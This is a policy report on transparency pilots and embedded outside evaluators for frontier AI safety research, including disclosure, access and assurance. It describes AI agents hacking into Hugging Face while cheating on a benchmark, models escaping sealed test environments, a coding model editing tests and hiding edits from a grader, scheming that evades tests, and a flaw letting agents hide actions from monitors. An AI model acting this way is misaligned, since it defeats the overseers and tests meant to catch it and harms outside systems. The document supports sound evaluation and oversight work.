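# Transparency pilots for AI safety research: design options and precedents from other sensitive fields

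## What developers know about the safety of their models and outsiders do not

A handful of companies hold most of the evidence about whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe, while users, regulators, insurers and other scientists rely on what those companies choose to release. Transparency pilots respond to this imbalance. A transparency pilot is a trial, limited in time and scope, in which a company that builds advanced AI lets outsiders see or publish some of its safety research, so that both sides can learn whether the arrangement is worth continuing. OpenAI began several in 2026, and Anthropic announced a programme of its own.

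People in the field call these companies frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a company that stops improving its models can lose the label. Probably none of the frontier models that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed as noteworthy in March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would meet that threshold now. The report also found that the industry had no settled norms about what to disclose, with gaps on safety practices and testing before release.

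### The evidence

Safety research covers whether a model behaves as its developer intended, what harm it could do, and whether its safeguards hold. Much of it consists of evaluations, in which staff give a model questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying. An evaluation produces a score and transcripts, which are the full record of what the model wrote and which tools it used on each attempt. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better because of it. Someone who reads the transcripts might spot this, but the score alone doesn't show it.

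Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to work out roughly when a behaviour appeared and whether a later fix removed it. Staff also record what went wrong during training and what they changed in response.

Developers also have monitoring data from their internal use of models. They run their own models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and automated monitors flag agent activity that looks suspicious. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists what a company could tell outsiders about this use: how long agents run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool the monitors, and roughly how many employees have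 access. Outsiders cannot answer any of these questions, though a company can answer most of them from its own records.

A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case draws on everything above, so a reader who sees the argument without the underlying files can judge whether it is internally consistent but not whether it is true.

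Little of this reaches the public in its original form. Developers usually disclose it through a system card, a report published alongside a new model. The card gives test scores, some description of the tests and perhaps a few transcript excerpts, but according to NPR it can contain few details of how the developer arrived at its results. It may also include outside testers' findings, on the company's terms. OpenAI, for example, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reports these findings "where possible and relevant". According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether the result holds outside those conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

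Companies publish some other information voluntarily. OpenAI described in a post how a new model, told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, followed a public benchmark's rules and submitted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI has also released data and code for tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning, except for tests that rely on private or restricted data. A few outside testers get checkpoints before a release, a practice that began with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Companies mostly do not share training incident records, raw monitoring data or the files behind safety cases.

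### Disclosure, access and assurance

Suppose a developer is training a model to write software by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Halfway through, a monitor flags transcripts in which the model has edited the tests so that broken code passes. Engineers fix the scoring program and resume training from an earlier checkpoint. The developer now has the transcripts, checkpoints from before and after the fix, a record of the change and the monitor's log.

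Disclosure means that the finding is public. The company might include a paragraph in the system card saying that the model cheated and that engineers corrected the problem. Readers learn something they would not otherwise have known, but they cannot check it.

Access means an outsider examines the evidence. She reads the flagged transcripts and a sample of the unflagged ones, runs both checkpoints on fresh tasks, and asks the engineers why they chose that repair. She may discover that the model went on cheating in a way the monitor does not catch. Unless she also has the right to publish, nobody else outside the company hears of it. This kind of access is fairly new. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

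Assurance means that an outsider vouches for a conclusion, for instance that the repaired training run no longer rewards cheating. People who will never see the transcripts can then rely on her judgement, provided they know what she looked at and have reason to trust her.

One of the November 2026 agreements closely resembles this invented example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with what the developer intended), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms, which include sampling checkpoints and reading training transcripts and records from monitoring.

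An earlier review at OpenAI shows that access can go much further than the other two. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to probe the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The two researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive material from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose whether it had. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not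 verified the fixes, so outsiders have only the company's word that those flaws are gone.

Audits also vary in how much assurance they give, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the top level the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Time and scope both limit what an audit can establish. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the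 model could speed up AI research. METR stated that its summary did not cover whether the model keeps to its intended goals, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so the assessment was not a general finding that the model is safe.

### Who might see the evidence

Developers often share evidence with some people and not others. The public usually gets the least detail. Vetted researchers are scientists whose identity and purpose someone has checked, and they could work with restricted test data of the kind OpenAI left out of its public release. Evaluators such as METR are organisations whose main work is testing models and judging the results. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen of them worldwide.

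Rival firms already have the expertise and tests to evaluate each other's models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, and both released their findings in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half. Neither company had to show the other how it trains its models, which presumably made the exercise easier to agree to.

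Governments receive evidence both by agreement and by law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later found two new vulnerabilities in it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's experts combined these vulnerabilities with an agent-hijacking technique to create an attack that worked about half the time. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries should contain.

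The last audience is the company's own board. Directors have the authority to stop a project, but they may not see the raw evidence unless someone brings it to them. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

### Why companies withhold it

Companies withhold evidence for three main reasons. The first is to protect trade secrets, which have commercial value because rivals lack them. An honest record of a training incident, for example, may also describe the training method. The second is security, since an account of where a monitor fails would help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get past it. The third is that some information is hazardous regardless of who owns it, such as a transcript in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon.

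Some of these reasons last longer than others. A pathogen recipe can't be patched, so the reason for withholding it lasts longer than the security reason, which usually no longer applies once a vulnerability is patched. Evaluators plan around such patches. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, provides for warning developers in advance about security vulnerabilities that have a feasible technical fix, and treats most flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category.

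Developers also withhold information to protect their reputations, though they are less likely to give this as a reason. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that summaries and confidential channels may not fully remove a developer's worry about looking bad. An outsider who sees only a redacted paragraph cannot tell whether the developer redacted it to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

### What makes a programme a pilot

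A pilot has a limited term, a stated question and a decision at the end. The question has to concern the access arrangement as well as the models. While safety research examines whether a model would covertly work against its developer, a pilot tests whether outsiders with a given amount of access find problems that staff had missed, or whether confidential material leaks when they are let in. The organisers can answer these questions only if they decide beforehand what to record.

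By this standard the November agreements are partly pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* uses the word "pilot", and the agreements have limited terms. The evaluator Apollo Research has four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer follow-on intended for early 2027. The decision at the end is less clearly defined. In a statement quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, but it names no result that would lead it to widen, change or stop the programme.

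### From July to November 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants OpenAI's nonprofit parent held accountable for the incident, says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. In both cases, the companies held the transcripts and training history that might explain what happened.

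After these incidents Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer's premises or systems and report independently. It promised them access comparable to that of an employee studying the same question. In response, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. Within days Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its commercial partner. On 22 September OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

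On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into technical systems;
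- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet to set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The four commitments do not require anyone to publish, and the auditor's report goes to the board, so a company could meet all four without giving the public the findings or the evidence.

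On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", its term for embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. That same week, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The agreements give the assessors varying access to checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff, but less than an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge to give outsiders the access of an employee, which went well beyond the accord's call for an outside auditor.

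## The case for publishing safety research openly

A developer that publishes by default releases its safety research unless it can give a specific reason for withholding part of it. Sixteen companies accepted a version of this rule in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. They promised to be open with the public about how they assess and manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). They also agreed to share what they could not publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. The companies and their critics therefore disagree mostly about how wide the exceptions should be and who has to justify them.

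In 2026, after its chief executive called for slower AI development, Anthropic wrote that everyone should try to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*. People who favour open publication take that literally, mainly because a safety test can have flaws its designers don't notice, and the person who would notice them may be a graduate student or a competitor whom the company would never have thought to ask.

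### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, make the argument in most detail. Their position paper addresses NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It concerns published claims that a highly capable model is below some danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. The argument has five steps:

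1. These claims have consequences. Companies use them to justify releases, and policymakers draw on them. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks containing such claims in 2025.
2. In most of machine learning, the more that depends on a result, the more the field expects its authors to share what others need to rerun it.
3. Safety claims go the other way. Researchers who report a result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, usually supply code, the model and a fixed test set. A company that reports how often its model refuses harmful requests usually gives a summary figure. If outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons, readers get a prose statement without the protocol. For the broadest conclusion, that the model's overall risk is low, readers can trace almost no method at all.
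4. The measurements behind these claims are easy to get wrong. Researchers often compare attack success rates that they measured in different ways. Models can give strategically dishonest answers that fool the monitors meant to catch harmful output, and they increasingly tell tests apart from real use.
5. Scientists find errors like these by rerunning each other's work. If no outsider can rerun a safety evaluation, its errors are likely to survive.

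The most consequential claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern Vishwarupe and colleagues call an "evidential inversion." They treat it as a flaw in measurement, so a reader can accept their argument without valuing transparency for its own sake.

The argument depends most on step three, which rests on the paper's own classification of typical cases, not on a count. It also leaves out the obvious explanation that some of the inversion may be caution, since a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon matters more than an image benchmark but is also more dangerous to publish. Caution does not explain, however, why companies leave out the reasons for a threshold, the instructions they gave to graders or the margin of error, because most of these would be of little use to an attacker.

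METR recently investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR stated that some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted from the public version. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the process. The public can therefore read the alarming conclusion without seeing some of the main reasons for it.

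Publication can let outsiders check a developer's conclusions. OpenAI released the biological risk tests it had run on its o1-preview model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that an independent analyst read them and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. If OpenAI had published only its conclusion, the analyst could not have seen how little the tests settled.

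### What companies publish now

Every year a group at Stanford scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 9-point fall in a weighted average of flagship developers' scores.

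The score covers much more than safety, including water use and the pay of data workers. The findings on evaluations are more useful for safety research. Companies say little about their methods, involve few third parties, and rarely give enough detail for anyone to reproduce a result. They also report little about train-test overlap, meaning test questions that were already in the model's training data.

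The scorers do not give credit for vague answers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI earned only one point across the first 29 indicators, which concern data and computing power. It earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Its statement that its data pipeline "includes rigorous filtering" scored zero because it didn't explain what the filters remove or how.

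The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Developers answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover how developers classify risks, how they test a model before it leaves development, whether they use incident reports or outside experts, and how they secure test environments and protect privacy.

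OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed that April, includes some answers that readers can compare with other documents. For example, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed GPT-4o before launch, and it links to the system card. It also states a rule that readers could hold it to later: a model that scores "Critical" for capability needs sufficient safeguards before the company develops it further. Other answers give readers nothing to check. OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, and it left blank the space for implementation documentation in the section on identifying risks.

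The OECD is now piloting a second version of the framework. Asking companies the same questions makes it easier to compare them and to see what they leave out. But OpenAI's answers mostly describe procedures, and checking whether a particular safety test was sound would still require seeing the test itself.

### Narrower claims and registered tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues do not want companies to publish everything. They propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper and place it in one of three tiers:

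- Public, the default. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and either the test data or a substitute for it, so that anyone can rerun the evaluation.
- Controlled. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary along with the reasons for each redaction.
- Restricted. Nobody outside sees the material. The claim can stay in the paper as context, but the authors can no longer use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

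The restricted tier is the cleverest part of the proposal because it penalizes secrecy. A company may withhold its evidence, but it must then claim less. The plan starts with a checklist for authors and moves in its second year to a pilot of confidential review of at most five papers per conference cycle.

The main weakness of relying on conferences is that developers make most of their release claims in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but a company can release a model without submitting anything for peer review.

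In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) asks for openness earlier in the process. Researchers would preregister their tests by depositing a dated plan before they see any results. The plan would state what they will measure and what would count as failure, so they cannot quietly move the threshold afterwards. They would also release datasets, model checkpoints and evaluation pipelines (the code that runs and scores a test) at the outset. They would report null and negative results, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Researchers who withhold something hazardous would have to list what is missing, justify withholding it, offer a way to get access and say when the decision will be reviewed.

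Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot to see how far current practice falls short. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, and one met the transparency standard. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This evidence is weak because one person did the coding and, with only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, so timing may partly explain why none did. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

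Releasing checkpoints is the least workable of these demands for a frontier model. A checkpoint contains the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Publishing a plan, a scoring rule or a list of failed tests carries far less risk.

### One test, released three ways

The invented developer from the previous section had a coding model that learned to edit tests so that broken code would pass. Its engineers have repaired the training process and want to know whether the model still cheats. They write 400 coding tasks that have no honest solution, so the model has to either report that it failed or tamper with the tests. They register in advance that the model will pass if it tampers in no more than 2% of tasks. A second AI model grades the transcripts and flags 6 of them, or 1.5%, so the coding model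 passes.

Suppose the company publishes everything on launch day. Someone reads the 394 transcripts that the grader cleared and finds 6 more in which the model hid its edits in a configuration file. The true count is therefore 12 of 400, or 3%, and the model has failed. Someone else notices that in many transcripts the model wrote that the task looked like a test, which suggests that it might cheat more often in ordinary work. But the company can't reliably reuse the test, because the tasks are now on the web, where later models may train on them.

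If the company publishes a summary, readers learn that the model tampered in 1.5% of tasks, below the 2% limit, but they can't find the 6 missed cases. A better summary would at least give the margin of error. With 6 cases in 400, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 3.2%, so the pass was far from certain even by the company's own count. Publishing that range would reveal nothing secret, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would require one for every numerical safety claim.

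The company could also delay release. On launch day it lodges the tasks, transcripts and grading instructions with an outside archive, which releases them six months later. It also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. During those six months the company can run the same tasks on its next model and compare the two fairly. Outsiders still find the 6 missed cases, but only after people have used the model for half a year, so delayed release does more to keep the company careful about its next claim than to protect this model's users. It also works only if the company sets the date beforehand, since otherwise the company is likely to hold back the most embarrassing results the longest.

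A compromise would be to release 40 of the tasks, with their transcripts, at launch and the other 360 later. Readers could then judge whether the tasks and grading instructions make sense, but they could not check the result, because a random sample of 40 would miss all 6 of the grader's errors slightly more than half the time.

### How far openness could go

The most ambitious version is AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI. AI 2040 describes an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development, and it compares four schemes for what the two governments and the public would see.

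| Scheme | What gets out | What stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and documentation, to everyone | Model weights, the model's internal activations, some datasets and training settings |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with redactions; researchers can come and go | Most research, though US and Chinese auditors can inspect it |
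| Algorithmic security | Finished model weights, sent only to the data centres that serve users | All research, along with the researchers and auditors, who cannot leave or send information out |
| Shutdown | Declarations of computing power and the results of physical inspections | No large-scale AI research takes place, so there is none to disclose |

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. Companies would do their research in special data centres that log all activity. Anyone could request material from the logs, and whatever left the building would go into a public database. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the model weights, which are very large files. Outsiders could also buy computing time inside and run experiments on unfinished models. This would avoid the problem with releasing checkpoints, since people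 could test a model without holding a copy.

The group's main argument for open publication is that regulators need independent advice. The experts who know the latest evidence mostly work for the companies the government would regulate. If the research were public, outside scientists could write their own risk analyses and officials could compare them.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff makes a related argument from experience. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to have an obvious link to the risk of misaligned models. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form humans cannot read, but could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small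 group within METR could discuss them. A friend of the staff member compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. When METR could talk to other experts, they raised considerations the small group had missed.

The same writer concedes that total transparency would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* calls such transparency burdensome and impossible without a sweeping international agreement, so a single company could not pilot it.

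METR's own proposals are more modest. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR points out that a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or if it pursues unintended goals while staff are using it. METR therefore wants developers to publish policies for unreleased models that cover how they decide to train larger ones, when they will disclose dangerous capabilities, and how they limit the risks of internal use. It also wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some assurance that companies follow these policies. In October 2026, METR added that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

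Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests that the law should require large developers to write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks. Publishing such a policy is much less burdensome for a company than publishing results, but outsiders also learn much less from it. They find out what the company has promised to do, but still need evidence of whether it did.

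### Objections and replies

Published tests can end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers will score well from memory, and a model that has read an alignment test may recognise it and change its behaviour. Delaying release helps, as does publishing sample tasks while withholding the rest. Test designers can also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from their data. All of these measures depend on developers filtering their data, and outsiders mostly cannot see whether they do. OpenAI scored zero on all three of Stanford CRFM's indicators about data processing. Contamination is therefore a good reason to hold back some test questions for a while, and also for companies to disclose more about their training data.

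Published details may also help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. METR replies that disclosure can be delayed, just as security researchers do not announce a software flaw the moment they find it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would send such material to their confidential panel. Both replies are sensible, but the tests that matter most, on biological weapons and cyberattacks, are the ones most likely to end up with a panel, so the public would still see least where the stakes are highest. Biosecurity has more experience than AI in judging how much can be published once the hazardous detail is removed.

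Companies worry more that rivals could copy their methods. Some safety research reveals little about those methods, such as the tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models. But Reuters reports, citing a person familiar with past dealings with the companies, that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, so they can't always publish information about those risks without revealing intellectual property.

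The AI Futures Project replies more boldly that copying would be good. If every discovery became public at once, companies would have less reason to race for the next one or to develop models whose reasoning humans cannot read, since rivals would immediately share any advantage. The group guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, against 47% under the filtered scheme and 14% under algorithmic security. If these guesses are anywhere near right, the filtered scheme protects fewer secrets than a company might expect. However, the argument works only if everyone has to publish. A single company in a voluntary pilot would give up its advantage and get nothing back from its rivals. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a narrower scheme, in which companies would let rivals' researchers use their internal models, but warns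 that this would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because firms that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. Experience with clinical trial reports gives a better idea of the drawbacks of disclosure in practice.

The hardest objection for open publication to answer is that companies may stop looking for problems they would have to publish. The AI Futures Project admits that its own preferred scheme has this problem, because research on how models misbehave can make a company look bad, and under total transparency the company could not hide the results. Preregistration exposes a company that buries a test's outcome, but not one that never runs the test. Under the rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, a company without evidence could not credibly claim that its model is below a threshold. This goes a little further, but it gives a company a reason to test only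 if it wants to make that claim.

Total transparency would let outsiders run the tests themselves, so a company that preferred not to know about a fault could not stop other people from finding it. Without such a scheme, outsiders still need a company's permission to look for faults inside it.

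## The case for outside evaluators working inside the company

When a company lets outsiders look for faults, it usually gives them a nearly finished model and little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model and limited information about it, which can make their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

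Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei want evaluators to see more than finished models. A finished model doesn't show how a problem arose during training, and a company's summary leaves out whatever its staff failed to notice. Evaluators who work inside the company could read its records and talk to its engineers.

### What a finished model does not reveal

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) contains the most detailed argument. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. To get past tests of the finished version, a scheming model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing visibly wrong while its developers have effective oversight. Its reasoning must also be too opaque for testers to work out what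 it would do in other circumstances.

A model might not meet both conditions until late in training. Halfway through, it might write openly about gaming its tests, and later training might stop it from writing about this without stopping the gaming. An evaluator who had tested the earlier checkpoints would know what to look for. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to spot midway through training, but is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside an experiment, so it is also unclear how to test for one.

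Apollo wants evaluators to examine three kinds of evidence from training:

- Checkpoints. The evaluator tests copies of the model from different points in the run. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or it can give the evaluator direct access, so that she can follow up on anything odd.
- Training data. The evaluator reads the example answers, tasks, scoring programs and transcripts that shaped the model. These can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour, which a separate test cannot.
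- Decisions. The developer keeps a log of what went wrong during the run and what its engineers did about it, and shares the log with the evaluator.

The log shows how engineers fixed a problem, which tests of the finished model might not reveal. When the invented coding model cheated by editing tests, its engineers fixed the scoring program and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. It would have been quicker to leave the scoring program alone and train the model on examples of honest-sounding reasoning. After either repair, the monitor might stop flagging transcripts, and the finished model might get the same test results. But fixing the scoring program removes the reward for cheating, whereas after the quicker repair the model would still be rewarded for cheating and might only have stopped writing about it.

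Apollo accepts that any one of these repairs can be reasonable, but worries that a developer who keeps training away warning signs will end up with a model that shows none, whether or not the underlying behaviour has gone. It admits that nobody knows how much of this training is too much.

Apollo also concedes that a developer's own staff know their training runs far better than an outside evaluator could. But its impression is that these staff are rushed and look mainly for faults that would harm the product, and a scheming model might still be a good product. Even a thorough internal check would not convince outsiders, because the company cannot publish the sensitive evidence behind it. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it plans to do such assessments itself.

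Evaluators can get some of this access without working inside the company. A developer could run Apollo's tests on its own checkpoints and send back the transcripts, and Apollo recommends that companies start trying this right away. The better reason for working inside is that outsiders often don't know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and find blind spots by talking to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no test of a model can establish.

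METR's proposed method for investigating incidents follows similar reasoning. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Transluce also expects to see information inside OpenAI that outside evaluators have generally lacked. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

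### METR's exercise with four companies

METR ran the earliest of the 2026 pilots from 16 February to 16 March, mostly without working inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI agents and how fast AI capabilities were progressing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies instead of any one model, so METR can repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a model launch, and it tentatively plans to do so in late 2026.

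METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR writes that the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access let it reach this conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

METR still relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It could have checked those statements if it had seen a training log of the kind Apollo proposes.

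A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an untried exercise. It also means that a company with something embarrassing to hide could have dropped out quietly, and METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

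For one part of the work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately, and METR included some of the findings in its report. The researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring, although METR thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

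### Two visits to OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident in July brought outside investigators into OpenAI's offices. METR sent two staff members and a Redwood Research employee it had under contract. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days on site at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days, which helps explain why they handed so much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had access to far more material than an outside tester normally would, but they did not have time to read it properly.

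The METR and Redwood researchers who separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system had three weeks. CNA reports that someone accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it, so part of their assessment may have been out of date by the time they finished. An evaluator who stayed longer could have tested the changes too.

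### Anthropic's choice of evaluators

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised to let evaluators such as METR verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Six days later the company announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to provoke bad behaviour in Anthropic's models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers.

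On 15 October Anthropic announced a much more detailed agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model) are off limits.

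Excluding architecture could matter for safety. In the spring, METR judged that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, basing this partly on information about their architecture. The companies' most capable models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A future design might remove that limit, and METR would then have to hear about the change from Anthropic or infer it from the model's behaviour.

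Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

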